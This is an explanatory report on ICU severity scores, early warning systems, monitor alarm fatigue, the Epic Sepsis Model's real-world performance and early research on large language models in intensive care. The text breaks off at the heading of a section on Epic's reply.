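# Large language models in intensive care: risk scores, early warning, alarm fatigue and clinical oversight

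## Risk scores, warnings and alarms in intensive care

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other vital organs are failing or may soon fail. It provides closer nursing than an ordinary ward, constant monitoring, and machines and drugs that do some of a failing organ's work. Clinicians there have long used numbers alongside their own judgement to estimate how sick patients are and how likely they are to die. Sorting patients by their estimated chance of a bad outcome is called risk stratification. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on text to read and write language. Researchers have recently begun giving them patient records and asking for an estimate, a judgement or an explanation.

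### The unit and its data

The simplest ICUs provide oxygen, basic monitoring and more nursing than a ward can. The most advanced have the full range of life support and take the sickest patients from a whole region. Staffing is the clearest difference between an ICU and the rest of the hospital. Under the Japanese definitions in *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission*, an ICU has at least one physician on site day and night and one nurse for every two patients, while a general ward has one nurse for every seven or ten. Well-resourced units must also employ at least two full-time intensivists, doctors board-certified in intensive care.

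Intensive care staff work with a lot of data that arrives at very different speeds. Bedside monitors continuously stream heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, and ventilators and drug pumps add their own data. Blood test results come back a few times a day. Nurses' notes, doctors' notes and radiology reports arrive as prose, which most of the tools hospitals have used until now could do little with.

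### Scores and alarms

A severity score sums up how ill a patient was at the start of the stay. *APACHE II* (1985) introduced the second version of the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, one of the best known scores. It combines 12 routine measurements with age and previous health into a total between 0 and 71. Across 5,815 ICU admissions at 13 hospitals, patients with higher totals were more likely to die in hospital. Staff enter the worst values from the first 24 hours, as *Predictive Value of SMART-COP for Adverse Outcomes in Older ICU Patients* explains. *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* (1993) converted its 17 variables into a probability of hospital death. Such scores are useful for comparing units or checking that two groups in a trial were equally sick. They make poor warnings because they don't change if the patient gets worse after the first day.

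Staff can repeat the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) throughout a patient's stay. It scores each of six organ systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting) from 0 to 4, giving a total between 0 and 24. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that its designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict death. Higher scores are nonetheless associated with higher mortality. The 2016 definition of sepsis, organ failure that results from the body's response to infection, also uses SOFA, so the 2025 update, SOFA-2, raises a difficult question about how to compare new sepsis research with old.

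Staff on ordinary wards also score patients repeatedly. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes the score that NHS England recommends for adults. Nurses give points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature according to how far each is from normal, and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. Patients who score 5 or more should have an urgent review, and those who score 7 or more should have an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

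The chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives a score of 6 to an alert patient with 22 breaths a minute (2 points), a saturation of 95% on room air (1), a systolic pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 105 (1) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1). If a nurse gives oxygen and the saturation rises to 97%, the patient loses one point for saturation but gains two for the oxygen, bringing the total to 7. Counting treatment as a sign of severity is sensible on a ward but would be much less informative in an ICU. Deep sedation adds 3 points and extra oxygen another 2, so many ICU patients would reach the urgent threshold from these two items alone.

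Ward scores also depend on how often staff take measurements. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) recommends measurements at least every 12 hours at a score of 0, every four to six hours at 1 to 4, and every hour from 5 upwards. The College advises against using the score for under-16s or in pregnancy, and says that staff's own concern about a patient should override a reassuring score.

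A bedside monitor or ventilator sounds an alarm or shows a light when one measurement crosses a limit, regardless of the rest of the patient's record. An alert is a software message to staff that a patient may be deteriorating, usually based on several measurements together. Both can cause alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or less often after many signals that needed no action.

### How to measure a warning

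Most warning software produces a score and issues an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event who are flagged, and specificity is the share of patients without the event who are not. Raising the threshold increases specificity but lowers sensitivity. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, measured both across 362,926 admissions to adult wards on seven US hospital campuses. The event was death on the ward or transfer to an ICU within 24 hours of a reading. With the threshold at 5, the original National Early Warning Score (NEWS) had a sensitivity of 51.5% and a specificity of 94.5%. At 7, sensitivity fell to 31.5% and specificity rose to 98.5%.

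The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SAPS II reached 0.86 for hospital death in the patients its developers set aside for validation. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, reported 0.79 for SOFA-2 on the first ICU day, against 0.77 for the original. In the ward comparison, NEWS reached 0.829 and eCART, a machine-learning model, 0.895. (Edelson is also affiliated with AgileMD, which markets eCART.) These figures can't reliably be used to rank the tools across studies, because the patients and events differed.

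AUROC depends only on the order in which a tool ranks patients. If a tool's predicted risks were accurate and a programmer halved them all, the AUROC would stay the same, but the predictions would be too low. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match observed rates, so about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should have the event.

SAPS II shows how a risk score's calibration worsens over time. Poncet, Perneger and colleagues (2017), in *Determinants of the calibration of SAPS II and SAPS 3 mortality scores*, applied it to patients at 120 European ICUs about two decades after its publication. The score predicted 1,568 deaths (30.1% of patients), but 1,194 patients died (22.7%). The error was small for low-risk patients, but among those with a predicted risk of around 75%, the actual death rate was about 25 percentage points lower than predicted. This was partly because some of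 the score's weights were out of date. A diagnosis of AIDS added 17 points in 1993, but only 9 when the researchers refitted the score to the newer patients. Calibration also differed between hospitals by more than chance could explain, so a unit that adopts a risk tool has to check the predicted percentages against outcomes in its own patients.

### Why rare events produce mostly false alerts

A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the event. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, and also, very heavily, on how common the event is:

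PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% screens 1,000 patients once.

| | 5% have the event | 1% have the event |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the event | 50 | 10 |
| True alerts | 40 | 8 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 2 |
| Patients without the event | 950 | 990 |
| False alerts | 95 | 99 |
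| PPV | 40 of 135, about 30% | 8 of 107, about 7% |

The system has the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns. At the lower prevalence, true alerts fall to a fifth, but false alerts hardly change because nearly all patients are free of the event in both cases. With sensitivity still at 80%, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.2% for half of the alerts to be correct at 1% prevalence.

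Real wards are closer to the right-hand column than one might expect. In the data of Edelson and colleagues, 4.6% of admissions included a deterioration. But software scores each patient many times, and even in patients who later deteriorate, most readings fall outside the 24 hours before the event. Calculating from the published figures, we estimate that only about 1% of readings fell within that window. At the threshold of 5, a NEWS reading therefore had a PPV of 9.5%, despite a specificity near 95%. Repeated scoring also increases the share of admissions that reach the threshold at some point. Only 6% of readings reached it, but 31.8% of admissions did so at least once, and about one in eight of those admissions went on to a deterioration.

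A better model reduces false alerts but doesn't eliminate them. At a similar sensitivity, eCART would have flagged 41,540 fewer admissions than NEWS and missed 66 more deteriorations, but its PPV per reading was still only 17.3%. Some of the alerts counted as false may have been useful. At four of the seven campuses, rapid response nurses, who treat deteriorating ward patients, were receiving alerts on their phones. If they treated a patient in time to prevent the event, the alert would be counted as false.

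Intensive care has higher base rates for some outcomes. Patients died in the unit in 8.1% of the 3.34 million ICU encounters behind SOFA-2, with rates ranging from 4.5% to 20.5% between cohorts. If the imaginary system from the table flagged patients likely to die during the stay, its PPV would be about 27% in the cohort with the lowest mortality and about 67% in the one with the highest. A high PPV in a paper may simply reflect sicker patients. The warnings staff can act on concern the next few hours, and they predict a much rarer event than death at any time in the stay.

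A warning with a low PPV can still be useful. Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, credit the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer with the idea that the decision to test or treat depends on the probability of disease, the risks of the intervention and the consequences of holding back. In its simplest form, if the benefit of catching a real event is nine times the harm of a false alert, staff should act on any risk above 10%. The right-hand column of the table shows about twelve false alerts for each true one. That ratio could be acceptable if the response is a two-minute look at the patient, but too high if it is a course of antibiotics or a move to another unit. The calculation works only with calibrated risks, and it leaves out alarm fatigue, in which each false alert makes staff a little less likely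 to respond properly to the next true one.

### What a language model does with a patient record

Most of the risk-prediction tools described so far are outcome-trained models, which are statistical or machine-learning models fitted to patient records in which the outcome was already known. The developers of SAPS II used 65% of their 13,152 patients to work out how strongly different measurements were associated with death, and set the score's weights accordingly. They then tested the score on the other 35%. When SAPS II gives a 30% risk of death, that figure is based on what happened to earlier patients with similar values.

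An LLM produces a risk estimate differently. Software converts the patient's record to text, including laboratory results and notes, and adds an instruction, such as a request for the chance of death in hospital. The model then generates a reply piece by piece, using patterns it learned from a very large body of text about how language tends to continue. A figure such as "30%" is generated in the same way as the rest of the reply. The training text may have covered a lot of medicine, and the figure may be accurate, but no step in the process has tied it to a group of patients of whom 30% died.

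An LLM can take in free text, and nobody has to decide beforehand which variables count. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a scoping review, which maps what a field has studied, identifies this flexibility as the main advantage over older methods. It also lists drawbacks. LLMs can hallucinate, that is, produce plausible statements that are false, and a slight rewording of the question can change the answer. SAPS II has faults too, but it always gives the same total for the same inputs.

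The two types can overlap. Researchers sometimes train a language model on known outcomes, or use one to convert notes into numbers that they feed into an outcome-trained model. In the rest of this report, "LLM" means a general model that answers from the text it is given, unless otherwise noted.

A large language model can do one of three jobs in intensive care. The first is to estimate a patient's risk from their record, much as SAPS II does. Early comparisons with doctors and with models trained for the task have had mixed results.

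As a second check, an LLM looks at a patient only after an existing tool has raised an alert, and judges from the notes whether the alert fits. Among the studies in the review, Savage and colleagues came closest to this in 2023. They used a small language model to screen reminders about preventing blood clots, on records from an ICU database, and cut unnecessary reminders by 20%. If an LLM dismissed 80 of the 99 false alerts in the right-hand column above, and wrongly dismissed one of the eight true ones, staff would receive 26 alerts instead of 107, and the PPV would rise from 7% to 27%. But the number of missed patients would rise from two to three, because the LLM would not review the two whom the first tool missed.

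The last use is as a monitoring agent, which checks each patient's new data on a schedule and decides whether to warn someone. In a 20-bed unit with hourly reviews, the agent would make 480 judgements a day, so even a specificity of 99% would mean nearly five false alerts every day. None of the studies that Shi and colleagues list tested such an agent.

### What researchers had studied by 2025

The review includes 41 of 2,342 papers from seven databases, searched up to 22 August 2025, and excludes preprints and conference abstracts. Nearly half of the 41 came from the United States. Some studies used LLMs to predict death or deterioration, while others had them answer examination questions, write discharge summaries, assign billing codes, translate teaching material or interpret blood gas results. GPT-4o correctly answered 93.3% of 1,181 questions from the European examination for intensive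 care specialists, scoring higher than the human physicians. However, examination questions supply the relevant facts, which in practice have to be picked out of a patient's record.

Nearly all of the studies were retrospective. The review mentions two studies with prospective data in its text but marks three in its table: one on the risk that patients on high-flow oxygen would need a breathing tube, one on deaths from sepsis, and one on blood gas results. According to the review, all three compared a model's answers with those of doctors or another model. Staff did not change patients' treatment because of the model's answers in any of the three.

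Shi and colleagues also judged most of the studies to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect, most often the analysis. Some reported accuracy without properly validating it on new data, or did not report calibration. In others, information from after the moment of prediction might have leaked into the inputs. Several relied on data that a working ICU would not have in real time. An early warning system cannot use a discharge summary, for example, because it is written after the deterioration the system is meant to predict.

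The review gives no count of studies that measured how using an LLM affected patients. It notes that current benchmarks rarely include outcomes that matter to patients, and its table of the 41 studies describes no trial in which staff received a model's output and researchers then compared deaths or length of stay. The models are old by now (GPT-4, which appears most often, dates from 2023), and newer ones may well do better on the same tests. But better test scores would not show whether using a model helps patients, because a model can rank patients well without changing their care.

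The review suggests that LLMs might merge near-identical alarms from monitors, ventilators and pumps, put the urgent ones first and attach reasons that staff can verify quickly, but it reports no results for this proposal. It also warns that a careless installation could add a second layer of notifications to the existing one, with explanations that nobody has time to check. It calls for preregistered prospective studies that measure deaths, ventilator-free days, time to critical treatment and length of ICU stay.

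## Bedside monitor alarms and how staff respond to them

Any new warning system in an ICU adds to the alarms staff already hear. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted those alarms in the five adult ICUs of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which had 77 beds for medical, surgical, cardiac and neurological patients. Throughout March 2013, a server stored every alarm, along with the heart, blood pressure and oxygen traces and the alarm limits nurses had set. The recording didn't affect care, so the ethics committee waived consent and the study could include all 461 patients.

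### A month of alarms in San Francisco

The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in the month. About 45% concerned heart rhythm, 24% a vital sign outside its limits, and 31% a technical problem such as a noisy signal or a failed sensor. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That averages 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse looking after two patients would hear roughly 187 in a 12-hour shift from their beds alone.

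Four nurse scientists checked all 12,671 audible alarms for six types of heart rhythm problem. For each alarm, they looked at ten seconds of the electrocardiogram (ECG) in all seven leads (different electrical views of the heart) and at the pressure and oxygen traces. They accepted an asystole (no heartbeat) alarm as true if arterial pressure fell to near zero at the same moment or the patient's record documented a cardiac arrest. They rejected it if, for example, any lead showed a heartbeat. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

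| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm) | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast run of abnormal beats) | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (slower run of abnormal beats) | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow abnormal beats) | 1,260 | 96.7% |
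| All six | 12,671 | 88.8% |

The alarms therefore had a positive predictive value of about 11%. A single patient produced 5,725 of them, or 45%, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, at least 79% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The nurse scientists reviewed only alarms that had gone off, so we can't tell from the study how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

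Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Guidelines recommended treating ventricular tachycardia in hospital only if it caused symptoms and lasted at least 30 seconds. The researchers found 168 true alarms for this rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Twelve of the 168 lasted at least 30 seconds. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

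### Why the monitors were wrong

The false alarms came more from how the monitor's software used good signals than from poor signals. Drew and colleagues rated the signal as poor in only 9% of the false alarms. Some hospitals have tried to prevent poor signals by replacing electrodes every day, before they loosen or dry out.

Monitors count heartbeats by detecting a spike in the ECG. The US standard requires manufacturers to ignore spikes smaller than 0.15 millivolts, but some manufacturers use a higher threshold, such as 0.5 millivolts, and may require the spike to reach it in more than one lead. A patient with small spikes can then appear to have no heartbeat. The patient with 5,725 alarms had small spikes in the six limb leads and an adequate one in the chest lead. A heartbeat was visible in at least one lead in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms.

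Movement caused other errors. Brushing teeth can produce a pattern that looks like ventricular tachycardia in six leads while the seventh shows a normal rhythm. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, so it could easily have misled a nurse. Staff had also switched on the pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers, and without it the software can mistake paced beats for a dangerous rhythm.

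Some alarms were accurate but had unsuitable limits. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular and often fast rhythm, with an average heart rate of 130 to 135. The monitor's upper limit for heart rate was the hospital's default of 130. Over six days the monitor issued 15,433 alarms for the high heart rate and another 15,296 for the atrial fibrillation, or 211 an hour in total.

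### Slower responses in a children's hospital

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia to find out whether nonactionable alarms change what nurses do. Half of the 40 sessions took place in the paediatric ICU, with children who needed a ventilator or drugs to support the circulation, and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras recorded the child, the monitor and every door and window through which staff could look in. Over 210 hours, they observed 5,070 alarms. They called an alarm actionable if it was accurate and either led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation.

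By that definition, 87.1% of the clinical alarms in the ICU and 99.0% on the ward needed no action, even though 75.6% of the ICU alarms correctly described the child's condition. In the ICU, 95% of heart rate alarms were accurate but only 1% were actionable, so better sensors would have eliminated few of them.

The researchers then timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured the time until the nurse entered or looked through a window or door. They grouped these alarms by the number of non-actionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours.

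| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | ICU: median response | ICU: 90% answered within | Ward: median response | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

The ICU median rose tenfold, but the highest group contains only 27 alarms. A statistical model fitted to the same data gave a smaller increase, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes, with a wide margin of error around the upper figure (4.3 to 12.7). On the ward, the median didn't rise steadily, and the difference was mainly in the slowest responses.

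These results are consistent with alarm fatigue but don't prove it. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurse was or how sick the child was. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reported later research by Bonafide and others that linked response times to the severity of the child's condition, the number of patients per nurse, time on shift and tiredness. The 2015 study also counted earlier alarms from the same child, and a nurse who has already checked that child many times may have good reason to expect another harmless alarm. Responding more slowly would then be a sensible reaction to a low PPV, but it would still delay help if the next alarm was real.

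The study can't show whether slower responses harmed anyone, because it measured response times rather than patient outcomes and very few alarms required staff to rescue a child. All five critical arrhythmia alarms in the analysis were false. The nurses also knew they were being filmed, and four said this made them respond faster.

### A death in 2010 and the accreditation rule

Evidence of harm comes mostly from investigations of individual deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a monitored patient at a US hospital who had a cardiac arrest in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services investigated and concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The finding relies on what staff remembered, and a single case can't show how often such deaths occur.

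In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued a safety alert that named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious alarm-related incidents. It then made alarm safety a national goal, with two phases, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released*. From January 2014 hospitals had to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms. From January 2016 they also had to put alarm policies into practice.

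The requirement still applies, and since January 2026 it has been part of the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025). These replaced the older set of goals without adding requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025). A hospital's written policies must cover suitable alarm settings, when staff can disable an alarm, who may change its limits, who may turn it off, and how staff monitor and respond to alarms. The goal sets no maximum number of alarms and no response time, so a hospital could have all the required policies and still expose its nurses to 187 alarms per bed per day.

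### Silencing, wider limits, delays and individual settings

The simplest remedy is to remove the sound from alarms that never lead to treatment. After the study, UCSF changed accelerated ventricular rhythm from an audible alarm to a text message, which it expected to eliminate more than 4,000 sounds a month, only about 1% of the total. The hospital had already silenced alarms for isolated premature beats, which still accounted for a third of all alarms in the count. Monitor makers had introduced the premature-beat alarms decades earlier, when doctors treated such beats with drugs. They kept the alarms even after a trial published in 1989 found more deaths with the drugs than with placebo.

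Staff can also widen the limits. Raising the upper heart rate limit from 130 to 150 would have stopped most of the high-rate alarms from the patient with atrial fibrillation, but no alarm would have sounded if the rate had risen to 145. Raising the threshold of a risk score involves the same trade-off.

A delay makes the monitor wait before it sounds, so brief changes don't set off an alarm. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) found that 87% of 565,413 pulse oximeter alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less, which suggests why a delay could help. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of stored data in which lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds would have cut alarms by 70%, though it had no data on patient outcomes. The right delay depends on how dangerous the condition is. At UCSF, a 10-second delay would have removed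 85% of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms. A 30-second delay would have removed more, but all 12 episodes that lasted that long were cardiac arrests.

Individual settings should work better than any default, because a normal value for one patient can be alarming for another, but it is hard to get busy staff to change them. UCSF nurses often left the defaults in place, and nurses in the Philadelphia hospital needed a doctor's order to change a limit. Drew and colleagues proposed that the monitor prompt the nurse. If a patient's heart rate averaged 135, for example, the monitor would offer a higher limit, and once treatment had lowered the rate, it would offer to restore the default.

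The evidence for these remedies is mostly counts of avoided alarms, and hospitals often introduce several changes at once. Trials could show whether patients and staff benefit. One trial, DECIBEL, received ethical approval in India in October 2025. It will test how audible alarms in intensive care and high dependency units contribute to delirium in patients and to burnout and alarm fatigue in staff. Its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry has no results yet.

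### A learned warning for circulatory failure

Another approach is to replace some single-measurement alarms with a model that combines many measurements. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues built one for adults at the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, using records from about 36,000 ICU admissions between 2008 and 2016. They described the method in a preprint, *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit* (2019), and then in *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit* (2020). They defined circulatory failure as a lactate level of at least 2 mmol/L together with either a mean blood pressure of 65 mmHg or lower or treatment with drugs to support the circulation. Lactate in the blood rises when tissues lack oxygen.

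The full model is an outcome-trained model that draws on 112 variables. Every five minutes it combines the results of many small decision trees into a score for the risk of circulatory failure in the next eight hours. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm and then stays silent for 30 minutes, unless the patient has an episode and recovers in the meantime. Without this rule, a patient at high risk could trigger an alarm every five minutes. (One of the LLM agents discussed later also suppresses repeat alerts.)

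On test data, the system raised at least one alarm before 90% of episodes, and 82% were identified more than two hours ahead. It produced 0.05 alarms per patient per hour, or 1.2 a day. This rate can't be fairly compared with UCSF's 187, because the Swiss system warns of only one condition. The area under its precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, was 0.63. PPV usually falls as sensitivity rises, so PPV was probably below 0.63 at the 90% setting.

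The developers also built a simple comparison model from the latest blood pressure, lactate and drug doses. Its AUROC was 0.88, against 0.94 for the full model. The gap in average PPV was much larger, at 25% against 47%, calculated for each five-minute reading rather than each alarm. Some of the full model's advantage may have come from the staff's own judgment, because its inputs included how often they took measurements, and doctors tend to order more tests when they are already worried.

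The researchers also tested a smaller version with 17 variables on MIMIC-III, a public US database. In the US data, 1.8% of readings came before an episode, compared with 3.1% in Bern. The researchers adjusted the US results to the Swiss rate to compare the two fairly, but staff in the US hospital would have seen a lower PPV than the adjusted figure.

All of these results came from stored records. In 2020 Inselspital, the Bern hospital, announced that the method could cut the number of alarms by 90%, that a prototype existed, and that clinical studies were needed before routine use. Even a reliable version could replace only some alarms, because staff need to know within seconds that a heart has stopped, and this model updates every five minutes.

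ETH Zurich's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON)* is a planned clinical study of 1,962 adults in the same hospital. Researchers will randomise parts of the ICUs to usual care with or without software called ICU Beacon, then swap the groups after a two-week break. Assessors who don't know which group a patient was in will judge the outcomes. Gunnar Rätsch, who helped develop the 2020 model, is a contact for the study, but the registry entry doesn't identify Beacon as that model. The entry lists the study as not yet enrolling. ETH Zurich planned to start in August 2025 and to finish collecting its main data in May 2027.

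Members of the same group also compared models with clinicians in *A study on intensive care early event prediction* (Burger, Pasquier and colleagues, 2025). In early results, published machine-learning models predicted circulatory and respiratory failure better than ICU clinicians did. ETH Zurich's *Assessment of Organ Failure Risk Predictions in ICU (AI4ICU-Obs)*, with 499 adults, appears to be the registration of this study. Its investigators had expected treating physicians to do about as well as the best models. They calculated the models' scores afterwards, so the comparison can't show whether clinicians would have made better decisions if they had seen the scores.

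### Language models as alarm filters

Using LLMs to sort bedside alarms is still mostly a proposal. Shi and colleagues suggest that LLMs merge and rank alarms, and their review includes a 2023 letter by Lu and colleagues that discusses early warning among possible uses of ChatGPT in intensive care. The closest test in the review screened blood-clot reminders, which came from the record system and could wait while software read the notes.

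Bedside alarms often need an immediate response. UCSF's monitors sounded an asystole alarm after five or six seconds without a detected beat, and a third of those alarms were true. An LLM that filtered them would have to receive the heart trace in a form it could interpret, answer within seconds and almost never dismiss a true alarm. Software that checks all seven leads for a heartbeat seems a more direct solution.

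LLMs may be better suited to finding patients whose alarm settings no longer fit. A model could identify from the notes that a patient's atrial fibrillation is permanent, detect that the monitor still reports it hundreds of times a day, and suggest a change for the nurse to approve. But the prompt that Drew and colleagues proposed could do much of this from the average heart rate alone, so a useful trial would compare the LLM with both that prompt and current practice.

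## The Epic Sepsis Model after it was installed in hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers had properly tested its accuracy. Like the Bern model, it was trained on outcomes and repeatedly scores each patient from the hospital's records. It warns of sepsis in emergency departments and wards as well as ICUs. Most studies of it pool all these patients, so their results don't describe intensive care alone.

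### A model supplied with the record system

Epic Systems released its sepsis model in 2018 as part of its electronic health record software. The developers built the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. At the time of the first large independent test of the model, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

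The first version of the model was a penalised logistic regression. This method gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. The inputs included vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record, such as whether the patient was on antibiotics. The model produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the threshold for an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

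The developers fitted the model to records of past patients, using hospital billing codes to identify who had sepsis and the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, to mark when it began. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who later tested the model, objected to both choices. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. And a model fitted to the moment when clinicians acted will mostly find patients whose sepsis they would have recognised anyway.

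### The test at the University of Michigan

Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published their test in 2021, covering 27,697 adults with 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They replaced Epic's billing-code definition of sepsis with one closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By that definition, patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

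The Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model issued alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and 843 of those patients had sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation reported that if they responded to every alert, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find each case of sepsis occurring in the next four hours.

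Most of the 843 patients didn't need the alert, because 660 of them received antibiotics in good time anyway. The model might have helped the other 183, who made up 7% of all sepsis cases and about one in 38 of the patients with an alert. Some news reports wrongly described them as 7% of the cases that clinicians had missed.

In MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, described one of his patients, whose rapidly worsening lung disease caused breathlessness and a fast heart rate. Two or three times a day, an alert in the record system raised the possibility of sepsis. Habib thought the repeated alerts distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

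### Traces of clinicians' own suspicion

Even an AUROC of 0.63 may have overstated how much the model could add to clinicians' own judgement, because of a problem researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The antibiotics push the patient's score over the threshold at 2.15 pm, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 3 pm. A study that compares the alert with the formal definition will count the alert as 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before it appeared.

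Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,582 adult hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays. The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians might already suspect sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. They evaluated the model over three periods, using a threshold of 6 for sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV).

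| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row looks impressive because it includes scores from after sepsis had set in. In the last row, the model ranked patients no better than chance and flagged only one in five of those who went on to develop sepsis.

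Leakage probably explains only part of the fall. Scores from before treatment also draw on less data, with a median of 22 orders in the record versus 79 by the time patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of the problem may be that sepsis is hard to predict that early.

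The orders are also an imperfect sign that doctors suspected sepsis. A lactate test was the first order in 47% of the stays with sepsis, and doctors also order it for other reasons. The same analysis would be harder to interpret in an ICU, where staff use lactate to monitor many kinds of circulatory problems.

### When the patients changed

A model's alert rate also depends on who is in the hospital. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. To check the nurses' reports, Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems for *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

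Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, as more patients had high scores. The hospitals had cancelled elective operations, and the number of inpatients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. If the number of alerts had stayed the same, the fall in inpatients would have raised the share to only about 14%.

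The researchers didn't test whether the additional alerts were correct, so the study shows a heavier load on staff but not that the model had become less accurate. Even correct alerts might have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics don't treat viruses.

Patient mix also differs between hospitals in ordinary times. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the first version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Such patients fill many ICUs.

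### Epic's reply

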